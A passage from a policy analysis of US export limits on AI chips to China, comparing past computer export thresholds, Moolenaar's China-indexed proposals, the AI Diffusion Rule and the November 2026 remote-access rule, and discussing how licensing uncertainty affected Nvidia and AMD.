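| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years. It did not change for three and a half years, and the two largest increases came at the end. In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with a different measure, and it later raised the limits under the new measure too.

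The justification came partly from a study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University, who asked which computers the government could realistically control. A machine was hard to control if it was small, cheap, easy to upgrade and sold through dealers in large numbers. The performance of the most powerful machine of this kind set the lowest sensible limit, because a stricter one would only burden honest exporters. The highest sensible limit depended on how much computing power important military uses required. If the lowest sensible limit rose above the highest, no limit was worth having.

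Goodman and colleagues concluded that computers of about 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in 1995, and they expected the figure to reach about 7,000 by 1997. The administration's limit for civilian buyers matched that forecast.

GAO found two significant limitations in the study, which was a key element in the 1996 decision. The study offered too little evidence that the machines were uncontrollable, and it did not assess what countries of concern could do with them. GAO's own analysis suggested that third-tier buyers could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market and had to follow American rules.

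The 1996 system also left exporters to decide whether a buyer was civilian or military, which GAO considered especially difficult in China. GAO also records that in 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations involving Russia and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

Congress responded by slowing the process down. The defense act for 1998 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Commerce, Defense, State and Energy each had 10 days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a license. To raise the notification level, the President had to send Congress a report on whether such computers were available from other countries, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. The new level could not take effect until 180 days after the report,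 a wait that Congress later cut to 60 days.

GAO also criticized the reports. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the President had not adequately justified the increase to 85,000 MTOPS, because his report did not cover all the important military uses at that level. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, which the administration had justified by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would soon be widely available. GAO surveyed 10 companies and found only one that had such a server. IT World Canada's *GAO* quotes the agency's conclusion that the decision was "analytically weak and appears to be premature".

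But GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the old limits ineffective because a buyer could link many weaker, uncontrolled computers into a cluster more powerful than any machine the rules would let it import. The Pentagon reached a similar view in a February 2001 report, according to Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001). It said that controls once aimed at the most powerful supercomputers had come to restrict "low- and midrange servers", and it recommended controlling software instead.

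### Where the comparison fails

Supporters of a rising limit argue that a fixed performance limit becomes absurd as technology advances. They are right about the bottom of entry 3A090. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, already above the threshold of 4,800. BIS will probably have to raise that threshold one day or make wider exceptions for ordinary computers.

The history of the limit on computer exports is a poor argument for selling China Blackwell chips. That limit rose because officials thought they could no longer control ordinary machines, not because the best American supercomputers had improved. The precedent better supports a limit that follows what buyers can get anyway. Limits based on Lutnick's "fourth best" or Trump's percentage would rise as American chips improved, even if China had no other source.

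Data-center chips are also easier to control than the servers of 2000. A few companies design them, TSMC makes most of the best ones, each costs tens of thousands of dollars, and dealers do not sell them to the public by the million.

Smuggling weakens this contrast but does not remove it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would exceed the power draw of any single AI data center operating in September 2026. Huang told senators that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). By the Stanford test, large-scale smuggling is a reason to ask whether the limit can be enforced. It could equally be a reason to enforce the limit better, since the government has far fewer sellers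 to watch than it did in 2000.

The Stanford method assumed that an important military task, such as simulating a weapon, needed a certain amount of computing power, and that a limit lost its purpose once buyers had that much. AI has no obvious threshold of that kind, because more computing power still lets a company train better models and run more copies of them. Officials therefore cannot conclude that a limit no longer matters just because China has passed a certain level of computing power.

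GAO's point about clusters, however, applies even more strongly to AI, since companies train the largest models on huge numbers of linked chips. Clustering is a problem for both fixed and rising limits, but it is worse for a rising limit, which lets every chip in the cluster improve.

### If Chinese chips stand still

The main objection to tying the limit to American progress is that the limit would rise even when China makes no progress. Moolenaar told Lutnick that keeping American technology as the bar would let Chinese AI develop "at a far greater speed". A month earlier he had complained that the H20 "far surpasses China's indigenous capability", as quoted in The Hill's *Top Republican on House China panel questions reversal of Nvidia chip curbs*. In his view, the H20 should be judged against Chinese chips rather than by its rank among American ones.

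Huawei's Ascend 910C, which Moolenaar's letter described as China's leading AI chip, has a reported TPP of about 12,500. Even if China never made a better chip, both rules would let it buy more powerful American ones over time. The generation rule would permit the H200, with about 1.3 times the 910C's TPP, while Blackwell led, and the B300, with 4.3 times, once Rubin led. Under the half rule, the limit would rise from 2.2 to 5.6 times the 910C's TPP. American engineers would have produced all of that improvement, and Chinese developers would already have had good reason to buy the H200.

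The dependence argument cannot justify the extra increase. It requires the permitted chip to be better than the Chinese alternative. If that alternative has not changed, the permitted chip does not need to change either. Lutnick's phrase "one step ahead of what they can build" describes a limit tied to Chinese chips, while his "fourth best" describes one tied to American chips. The two limits agree only when both countries' chips improve at the same pace. If Chinese chips improved faster, the fourth-best American chip could fall behind them, and sales would stop even though they were allowed.

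Supporters have two better replies. One is that the case is artificial, because Chinese chips are improving. That is true, but it supports raising the limit by as much as Chinese chips improve. The other is that officials could calculate the limit from public figures and chipmakers could plan for it, because Nvidia and AMD publish data sheets for their chips and announce new generations years ahead. Nobody outside China knows as much about how good Huawei's next chip will be or how many Huawei can make, and Moolenaar's alternative would depend on a yearly intelligence assessment of both.

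## The case for a limit tied to Chinese chips and total computing power

In an August 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, proposed two limits. American companies could sell China only chips slightly better than those Chinese companies can make themselves, and China's total AI computing power could not exceed 10 percent of America's. A new American chip would not raise the first limit, and it would raise the second only by adding to America's total. BIS has not adopted either limit.

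### The rolling technical threshold

Moolenaar calls the first limit a "rolling technical threshold". Each year, American intelligence agencies would assess, with at least medium confidence, how good China's AI chips are and how many it can make. BIS would then identify "the most advanced chip China can produce domestically at a commercially relevant scale" and set ceilings slightly above that chip's performance. The ceilings would cover TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. American officials have already used all four measures, the first two in entry 3A090 and the other two in the April 2025 notice about the H20.

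Under this test, a chip's generation would not determine whether it could be exported. Nvidia could sell China a Rubin chip on launch day if it had slowed the chip to Huawei's level, but it could not sell an older Hopper chip that was far better than anything Huawei made. The limit would rise at the next assessment if Chinese chips had improved, and would stay the same if they had not, even for five years. Nobody would have to decide separately whether to allow Blackwell exports.

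Moolenaar argues that selling even moderately better chips than China can make would hurt American AI developers and cloud companies, which compete with the Chinese buyers. A chip that barely beats Huawei's would preserve China's dependence on American hardware with the least harm, because many buyers would still prefer it for Nvidia's software.

The letter does not say how large a "marginal" improvement is or how many chips make a "commercially relevant scale". The calculations below assume a margin of 10 percent, but choosing a threshold for scale is harder.

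### Which Chinese chip to use

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has a lower TPP than the older 910C. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 2,000 trillion at 4 bits, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Either figure gives a TPP of 8,000, about a third less than the 910C's 12,500. The 910C scores higher because it combines two earlier chips in one package, as TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) explains.

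Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same computing power. The 950PR has 1,600 GB/s of memory bandwidth and is mainly for running models, while the 950DT has 4,000 GB/s and can also train them. As of 2025, Huawei planned to release the Ascend 960, with twice the computing power, in the last quarter of 2027. Its TPP of 16,000 would be about 1 percent above the H200's.

Huawei changed that plan at its annual conference in September 2026. It split the 960 into two versions as well and moved the training version, the 960DT, to the first quarter of 2027. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the 960DT's memory bandwidth as 9,600 GB/s, more than a B300 has. According to Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026), the other version, the 960PR, will have twice the expected 4-bit speed. If that means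 twice the speed in the 2025 plan, the 960PR's TPP will be about 32,000.

The table shows where the threshold would fall for each chip if American officials chose it as China's best. It assumes that the 960DT keeps the computing power planned in 2025.

| Chinese chip used | Its TPP | Its memory bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP limit | Bandwidth limit (GB/s) | Which of the H20, H200, B30A and B200 would pass |
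|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1,600 | 8,800 | 1,760 | None |
| Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | about 3,200 | 13,750 | 3,520 | None |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 | 8,800 | 4,400 | H20 |
| Ascend 960DT | 16,000 | 9,600 | 17,600 | 10,560 | H20 and H200 |
| Ascend 960PR | about 32,000 | Not included | 35,200 | Not included | All but the B200, on TPP alone |

A low estimate for 2027 would be that Huawei can make only the 950 at scale, in which case China could buy the H20 at most. A high estimate would be that Huawei can make the 960PR at scale, which would make the TPP limit four times as high. China could then buy the B30A, which the White House refused to allow in 2025, and the B200 would exceed the limit by about 2 percent.

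The 910C raises a different problem, because it is unclear whether China can make it. *Moolenaar: U.S. Winning the AI Race* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025) quotes a December letter in which Moolenaar said the evidence pointed to Taiwan and South Korea as the source of the chip, and doubted that China could produce it domestically "at scale, or even at all". If he was right, officials should ignore the 910C when they set the threshold, even if Chinese data centers contain many of them.

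Officials would also have to avoid setting limits that combine the best features of different Chinese chips. If they took the TPP limit from the 960PR and the bandwidth limit from the 960DT, they would permit an American chip that could be much better than either. They could prevent this by requiring each American chip to stay close to one Chinese chip on all four measures.

A yearly assessment could also go out of date quickly. Analysts who relied on Huawei's published schedule in August 2026 would have expected the 960 in late 2027. A month later, Huawei moved the training version forward by nine months, according to *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026). Intelligence agencies may know more than Huawei publishes, but after such a surprise BIS would have to either revise the limit early or keep one that no longer matched its purpose. Waiting to revise the limit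 would be safer, since a scheduled chip is not yet in production.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Moolenaar's letter cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make up to 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. That figure is too old to use for 2026. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

More recent evidence points to larger numbers than the 2025 projection:

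- Huawei says that customers have deployed more than 1,000 supernodes, or large linked systems, built from the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A full-size system holds 384 chips, so these could contain about 384,000.
- DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). By TPP, that is equal to about 81,000 H200s.
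- Huawei is deploying and testing a cluster with 256,000 accelerator cards, according to an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix.

These figures do not give a yearly total, because some of the 910Cs probably contain Taiwanese silicon, the DeepSeek order is only a plan, and the last two items could overlap. But the figures would be hard to reconcile with output that had stayed at 200,000 a year.

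There is also good evidence of a shortage. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters in September that 950PR supply was not very large and that the 950DT systems for training were still in testing. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) describes a "candid admission that supply cannot keep up". The Straits Times reports that Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, blaming tight component supply.

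China's output of AI chips depends heavily on how many working chips Huawei gets from SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker. In February 2025, the *Financial Times* put the yield of Huawei's AI chips, the share that work, at close to 40 percent, up from 20 percent a year earlier. A rise to 80 percent would double output without any new machines. Factory capacity also limits output. 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*, a July 2026 article in a Chinese technology outlet, says that Huawei has 43 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity this year and its rival Cambricon has 11 percent. An estimate based on Huawei alone could therefore miss a large part of China's production.

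Market shares are a poor substitute for production figures. The headline of the Phoenix article says Huawei's share of the Chinese market has passed Nvidia's, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts forecast an even larger shift. But Chinese companies could supply 90 percent of the market with very few chips if Nvidia sold almost none there.

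A reasonable low estimate for Huawei's 2026 output is 200,000 chips with the 950's performance, and a reasonable high estimate is 600,000 with the 910C's. In TPP, these equal about 101,000 and 474,000 H200s. The Commerce Department reportedly approved almost 580,000 Nvidia chips for sale to China, which is more than even the high estimate if all of them were H200s. By quantity, the approvals were far more than a small supplement to what China makes.

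### A cap on China's total

A limit on each chip does not stop China from buying weaker chips in enormous numbers, which Moolenaar calls "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". His second limit would cap China's total computing power at 10 percent of America's. BIS would add up the computing power of the chips China makes and the chips sold into China, and could refuse a license because of how much the shipment would add.

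The cap would leave China room to increase its computing power substantially. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States would have a 30-to-1 lead without chip exports. That puts China at 3.3 percent of the American total, so it could triple its computing power before reaching the cap. In his letter, Moolenaar compares Huawei's 200,000 chips with the roughly 14 million that American companies were deploying in 2025. On that count, China was at 1.4 percent and could grow its total sevenfold.

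Much of the difference probably arises because Moolenaar counted chips, whatever their power, while the institute estimated computing power. The letter does not specify a unit for the cap or whether it would apply to chips added in a year or to all chips in use. BIS could use TPP, but it would then need to know how many chips of each model American companies had installed, and the companies do not publish those numbers.

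Moolenaar's two limits also respond to Chinese progress in opposite ways. The performance limit rises as Chinese chips improve, but the cap leaves less room for exports as China makes more chips. If the institute's ratio reflects the low estimate of Huawei's output, then under the high estimate China would have nearly five times as much computing power of its own, or about 16 percent of America's. The performance limit could then allow a chip nearly as good as the B200, but the cap would prevent BIS from licensing any.

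That outcome would fit Moolenaar's aim of keeping a large lead, but it would end the sales that were supposed to keep China dependent. He expected a low cap to be compatible with "China's dependence on U.S. hardware" because he thought China would have no good alternative to American chips for the foreseeable future. The two aims become less compatible as Chinese production grows.

One advantage of the conflict is that it makes the estimates harder for Beijing to manipulate. If China exaggerated its output to get access to better American chips, it would reduce the number it could buy. If it hid its output to keep room under the cap, the United States might conclude that China's best chips were not in large-scale production, and the performance limit would stay low. Beijing's best course would be to show that it could make an excellent chip in just enough volume to count as large-scale production.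 Huawei's September announcements came fairly close to that, with faster chips on an earlier schedule but too few to meet demand, although the company had ordinary commercial reasons to disclose both.

Huawei's interests also differ from those of its customers. Huawei would gain if Washington underestimated its chips, because a low performance limit keeps better Nvidia chips out of its home market. DeepSeek and other AI developers would gain if Washington overestimated them.

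Hidden stockpiles are a more serious problem. Moolenaar's December letter says TSMC made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company. If all were the type that Huawei pairs in the 910C, they would be enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs, more than seven times the 2025 production estimate. Huawei would also have needed enough memory chips to finish them, and some would have failed during packaging. American officials cannot easily tell how many are installed and how many remain in warehouses.

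Officials could ignore this stock when setting the performance threshold, because China cannot replace it. They would have to count it for the cap, since a Taiwanese-made chip trains a model just as well as a Chinese-made one. Moolenaar's formula does not clearly count it, because the silicon was not Chinese production and the sale was not a licensed export. Smuggled Nvidia chips count as "sold into China" only on a generous reading, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are neither Chinese production nor sold into China. Omitting a million chips would matter much more than choosing between a 10 and a 12 percent cap.

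### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has written limits on total computing power for other countries before. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration published a week before leaving office, divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies faced few limits. China and other arms-embargoed countries remained under a presumption of denial. Most other countries received allocations measured in total processing performance (TPP).

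Each country in the middle group could import chips with a total TPP of 790 million from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. A single buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, in small orders that did not count toward that allocation, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. Approved data center operators had their own, larger allocations, which rose during the three years.

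The rule set percentage limits for the largest American and allied cloud companies. A company with the highest level of approval could place no more than 7 percent of its total AI computing power in any one middle-group country, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States. These limits would have grown automatically as the companies installed newer chips, much as Moolenaar's 10 percent limit would.

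The fixed allocations would not have grown in the same way. In its published answers to questions about the rule, BIS said it was not setting allocations for later years because security needs and the AI industry kept changing. It presented the three-year plan as a way to give companies predictability, but a country that wanted to build a data center in 2028 would not have known its allocation.

The system was never tested because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, including the special permissions for approved buyers and the controls on AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. According to Morrison Foerster, the 18-month gap between the announcement and the removal left companies unsure which parts still applied.

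### The November 2026 rule

The document that removed the AI Diffusion Rule also introduced a different limit on total computing power, which applies to Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully import.

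Pressure to change this had been building. The House had passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the new rule also followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

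BIS regulated the chips in the data center instead of declaring renting to be an export. A company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer restricted chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total. The rule also covers subsidiaries of those companies but exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

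The threshold applies to a single data center or to several linked ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers count as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could divide one large cluster among several buildings and keep each below 12,000,000 TPP.

A Chinese company can still rent from many unlinked data centers. Ten centers providing 11 million TPP each would give it the equivalent of almost 7,000 H200s. These chips would be of limited use for training one large model, which requires them to exchange data constantly, but they would work well for running finished models. The rule is therefore much better suited to slowing the training of new models than to limiting China's total use of AI.

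If a data center's owner begins renting to Chinese customers after the original sale and exceeds the threshold, that change of use may also require a license, even if the owner had no part in the export. Data centers that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days from November 19, 2026 (until February 17, 2027) to get a license. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions".

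The rule separately requires a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of total computing power. A Malaysian-owned company needs a license for its first H200, even if it has no Chinese customers. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) states that American-owned companies keep their exemption only if they file monthly reports. BIS thus limited total computing power for renting but kept the older chip-by-chip test for shipments to countries where it fears diversion.

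Moolenaar proposed that Chinese companies be allowed to rent only the chips they would be allowed to buy, and that cloud companies record how those chips were used. Under the November rule's rental threshold, a Chinese company could instead rent a small number of Rubin chips abroad even though it cannot buy any at home. The chip's generation matters only because a faster chip uses up the total computing power allowed sooner.

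### The same total in newer chips

The table converts the November threshold and the two main allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule into numbers of chips.

| Chip | 12 million TPP (November rule, per data center) | 26.9 million TPP (Diffusion Rule, per buyer each year) | 790 million TPP (Diffusion Rule, per country for three years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 758 | 1,699 | about 49,900 |
| B200 | 333 | 747 | about 21,900 |
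| B300 | 222 | 498 | about 14,600 |
| Rubin | 86 | 192 | about 5,600 |

The number of chips allowed falls with each generation, but their total computing power stays the same by the official measure. BIS therefore doesn't need to decide whether Rubin is acceptable or calculate a new limit for it. This is the simplest treatment of successor chips in any American rule so far.

The limit is less neutral for some kinds of work than for others. A customer who needs higher precision gets less from the same allowance with B300s or Rubins than with earlier chips. A data center with 333 B200s has the same total 16-bit speed as one with 758 H200s, but one with 222 B300s has a third less, and one with 86 Rubins has less than half as much. Total memory bandwidth also falls by about half between the H200s and the Rubins.

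This gives operators a reason to serve Chinese customers with older chips, or with chips that do not count. The November rule covers chips listed in entry 3A090, and the H20 falls just outside that entry, so a data center could apparently offer Chinese companies any number of H20s without needing a license under the rental provision. Moolenaar's warning about weaker chips also applies here, since 5,000 H20s have more than five times the total memory bandwidth of 758 H200s.

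The threshold is also low. The H800s that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model had a total TPP of about 32 million, so a similar cluster abroad would have almost three times the TPP allowed. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 chips. At a TPP of 140,000 per chip, one rack stays below the threshold and two exceed it. If BIS counted Rubin's higher 4-bit speed, the TPP would be 200,000 per chip and a single rack would exceed the threshold.

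A limit on total computing power removes the need to approve each generation, but someone still has to decide whether the total should change. As chips improve, smaller and more ordinary installations will reach 12 million TPP, as happened with the old limits on computer exports. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster says companies should address the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers.

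## How uncertainty about the next chip affects chipmakers

Supporters of each of the three kinds of limit say it would let companies plan ahead, which chipmakers have rarely been able to do since 2022. Nvidia and AMD together have written off more than $5 billion of chips and orders meant for China. Nvidia also left sales of AI chips to China out of every quarterly forecast it made in 2026. Uncertainty did not cause all of this, because a company also loses sales when it knows Washington will refuse a license or when Beijing tells customers not to buy.

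### Why a company may wait

Ben Bernanke argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) that a company may do better to delay an investment it cannot reverse, even one that looks profitable today, if it will soon learn something that affects whether the investment pays. The company gives up some early profit by waiting, but avoids investing in the cases where it would regret it. Under what Bernanke called the "bad news principle," only the possible bad outcomes make a company hold back, because it can still invest later if the news is good.

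*Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), a textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, treats the chance to invest later as a valuable option that a company gives up when it invests. An investment therefore has to earn enough to cover both its cost and the value of that option.

*Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017), by Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão, applies this reasoning to trade. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its goods entered the United States at low tariffs, but the President renewed those rates only a year at a time and Congress could vote to end them. The United States then made the rates permanent. Tariffs barely changed, but the paper estimates that removing the threat of higher ones accounts for over a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005. Entering the American market costs money, and more exporters were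 willing to spend it once the low rates were permanent.

The comparison with AI chips is imperfect because Chinese exporters already had favorable terms and feared losing them, whereas export of a new AI chip is refused by default. The US government could therefore also end the uncertainty by making the refusal permanent, which would not increase anyone's exports.

### A chipmaker that must decide a year early

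This example uses invented figures and ignores interest. A chipmaker can reserve factory capacity for 100,000 chips designed for China, at a total cost of $1 billion. It must commit a year before it learns whether BIS will license the chip.

If BIS grants the license, the company sells the chips for $2.5 billion and makes a profit of $1.5 billion. If BIS refuses, the company recovers only $200 million from spare parts and other buyers, and loses $800 million. The company could instead reserve capacity after the decision. Its chips would then reach customers a year later, when they face better competition, and the profit would be $1 billion.

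| | License granted | License refused | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve capacity now | $1.5 billion profit | $0.8 billion loss | $0.35 billion |
| Wait for the decision | $1 billion profit | Nothing | $0.5 billion |
| Know the answer in advance | $1.5 billion profit | Nothing | $0.75 billion |

If the chance of a license is 50 percent, reserving now is profitable on average, but waiting is better. The company should reserve early only if it puts the chance above about 62 percent. Between 35 and 62 percent, it delays an investment that would be profitable on average.

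The example also shows how much of the company's loss comes from restriction and how much from uncertainty. A company certain of a license would make $1.5 billion, while the company in the example waits for the decision and expects to make $500 million. Of the $1 billion difference, $750 million comes from the 50% chance of refusal and $250 million from learning the answer late. A more predictable policy that refused licenses for just as many chips would save the company only $250 million.

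Bernanke's principle holds here too. If a license became worth $1 billion more, whether the company reserved early or late, the 62 percent threshold would not change. The threshold depends on how much the company would lose after a refusal and how much profit it would give up by waiting. If other customers would buy the unsold chips at 90 percent of cost, the loss would shrink to $100 million and the threshold would fall to about 17 percent. Reserving early is therefore much less risky for a chip that sells around the world, like the H200, than for one designed for China alone, like the H20.

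Scarce factory capacity makes a chipmaker less willing to set production aside for China before it has an export license. If the company could use the same factory lines to make chips for American buyers at a guaranteed profit of $1.2 billion, it would need to be about 87 percent sure of a license before reserving them for China.

### What the H20 cost Nvidia

Nvidia had already committed to making more H20s when the government told it in April 2025 that the chip needed a license. According to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, manufacturing lead times for some of its products have exceeded twelve months, and the company may secure supply by paying deposits and placing orders it cannot cancel.

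Nvidia first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase obligations. It recorded a smaller charge of $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. The charge equaled about 2 percent of its revenue for the fiscal year. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, fell by 3.9 percentage points that year, and the charge accounts for roughly half of the fall.

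Nvidia would have avoided almost all of this write-off if the government had announced the same requirement a year or more earlier, because it would not have built the chips. It would still have lost the sales, which were a result of the restriction itself. Nvidia said it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s in the quarter when it received the notice, and it expected to lose another $8 billion in sales in the next quarter.

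The unsold chips had little value elsewhere. Nvidia (2025) reported about $650 million of H20 sales outside China for the quarter ended July 27, 2025. These sales let it reverse $180 million, or 4 percent, of the write-off.

Regaining permission hardly helped either. In August 2025, Nvidia (2025) left the H20 out of its forecast even though some customers had licenses. It told analysts that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased, but by late January 2026 it had earned about $60 million under those licenses. Beijing was discouraging purchases by then, so a clearer American policy might not have raised the figure much.

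### Forecasts that leave China out

Nvidia's 2026 forecasts assumed no revenue from data-center computing chips in China, although BIS had been willing to consider H200 licenses since January.

| Forecast made | For the quarter ending | Forecast revenue | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | April 26, 2026 | $78 billion | $81.6 billion |
| May 2026 | July 26, 2026 | $91 billion | $96.2 billion |
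| August 2026 | October 25, 2026 | $108 billion | $115.8 billion |
| November 2026 | January 31, 2027 | $130 billion | Not yet known |

Nvidia stated the assumption in February and was still using it in August (Nvidia, 2026). In the following quarter, the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China. Its total revenue beat the forecast by $7.8 billion, so those sales account for a little under a third of the difference.

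Nvidia was taking the risk of making chips for China while telling investors, through its August forecast of zero sales there, not to count on selling them. Given its lead times, it had probably made or started most of the chips it sold by October before it published that forecast.

Nvidia had, however, become more cautious about when it committed manufacturing capacity. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that Nvidia had moved capacity at TSMC from the H200 to Rubin. Later that month Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that Chinese customers had placed orders and that Nvidia was restarting H200 production. This is close to the waiting strategy in the example, since Nvidia used the capacity elsewhere until it had both licenses and orders. It is hard to say whether the licenses or the orders mattered more. Nvidia said in its *2026 Annual Report* that it did not yet know whether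 China would allow any H200 imports, so it was waiting for decisions from both the US and Chinese governments.

The other use of the capacity, making Rubin systems, was very profitable. Rubin brought in $20 billion in the same quarter, about eight times as much as the licensed Hopper chips, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia would have had good reason to favor Rubin even with a guaranteed license.

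There is no sign that uncertainty about China has slowed Nvidia's overall investment. Nvidia spent $13.4 billion on research and development in the six months to July 26, 2026, 62 percent more than a year earlier, and its inventories grew by almost half in those six months. Its supply commitments then rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The new total is three times the revenue Nvidia expects in the next quarter. The theory predicts that companies will hesitate only over investments that depend on the uncertain decision. Few of Nvidia's do while buyers outside China take nearly everything it can make.

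### The halt in November 2026

On November 17, 2026, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, Reuters reports. BIS had not withdrawn its H200 policy.

China's restrictions on H200 imports are the best-documented obstacle. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, and if Nvidia could not deliver what it had already made, it had no reason to ship more. But the restrictions were already in place when Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips.

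Domestic politics may also have influenced the decision. Huang had resigned the week before, facing allegations that included an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) describes heightened scrutiny of the company's sales to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia also unveiled a board committee to oversee export controls and trade risk on the day of the announcement. Harvey Jones, the new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If the new board leadership wanted to lower the company's political risk, it could have given up 2 percent of revenue at little cost.

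American rules are a weaker explanation. BIS had released its remote-access rule the day before, but that rule deals mainly with data centers outside China. The AI OVERWATCH Act was a more direct threat because its Senate version would have canceled existing licenses. Nvidia might have stopped early to avoid holding chips it could no longer ship, which would be a true effect of uncertainty, but no public evidence shows that it did.

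### AMD's smaller version of the same problem

The April 2025 requirement also covered AMD's chip for China, the MI308. AMD recorded about $800 million in inventory and related charges in the second quarter of 2025 and estimated that the restriction would cost it $1.5 billion in revenue that year. The charges equaled 2.3 percent of AMD's annual revenue, nearly the same share as Nvidia's.

AMD recovered far more of its write-off than Nvidia did. In the last quarter of 2025, AMD sold about $390 million of MI308s to China and reversed about $360 million, or 45 percent, of the write-off. Nvidia earned only $60 million from licensed H20s in roughly the same period. The administration had offered both companies the same terms, so something other than the stated American policy must explain much of the gap. Chinese officials had singled out the H20 for criticism, which may have deterred Nvidia's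 customers more than AMD's. AMD may also have obtained its licenses for different customers.

AMD, like Nvidia, was careful not to promise more sales to China. In February 2026 it forecast about $100 million of MI308 sales there for the current quarter and did not forecast any beyond that. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that the situation was changing too quickly to forecast further, and that AMD had applied for licenses for the MI325X.

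The MI325X's TPP is only 0.4 percent below the January 2026 limit, so AMD could not make the chip even 1 percent faster without returning to a presumption of denial. Every later chip in AMD's Instinct line is well above the limit:

| AMD chip | TPP from AMD's advertised speeds | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI325X | about 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| MI350X | about 55,000 | 8,000 | No |
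| MI455X | about 160,000 | about 19,600 | No |

The MI350X's high TPP figure comes from 6-bit arithmetic, which the chip performs as fast as 4-bit. If calculated from 8-bit arithmetic instead, its TPP would be about 37,000, which is still far too high.

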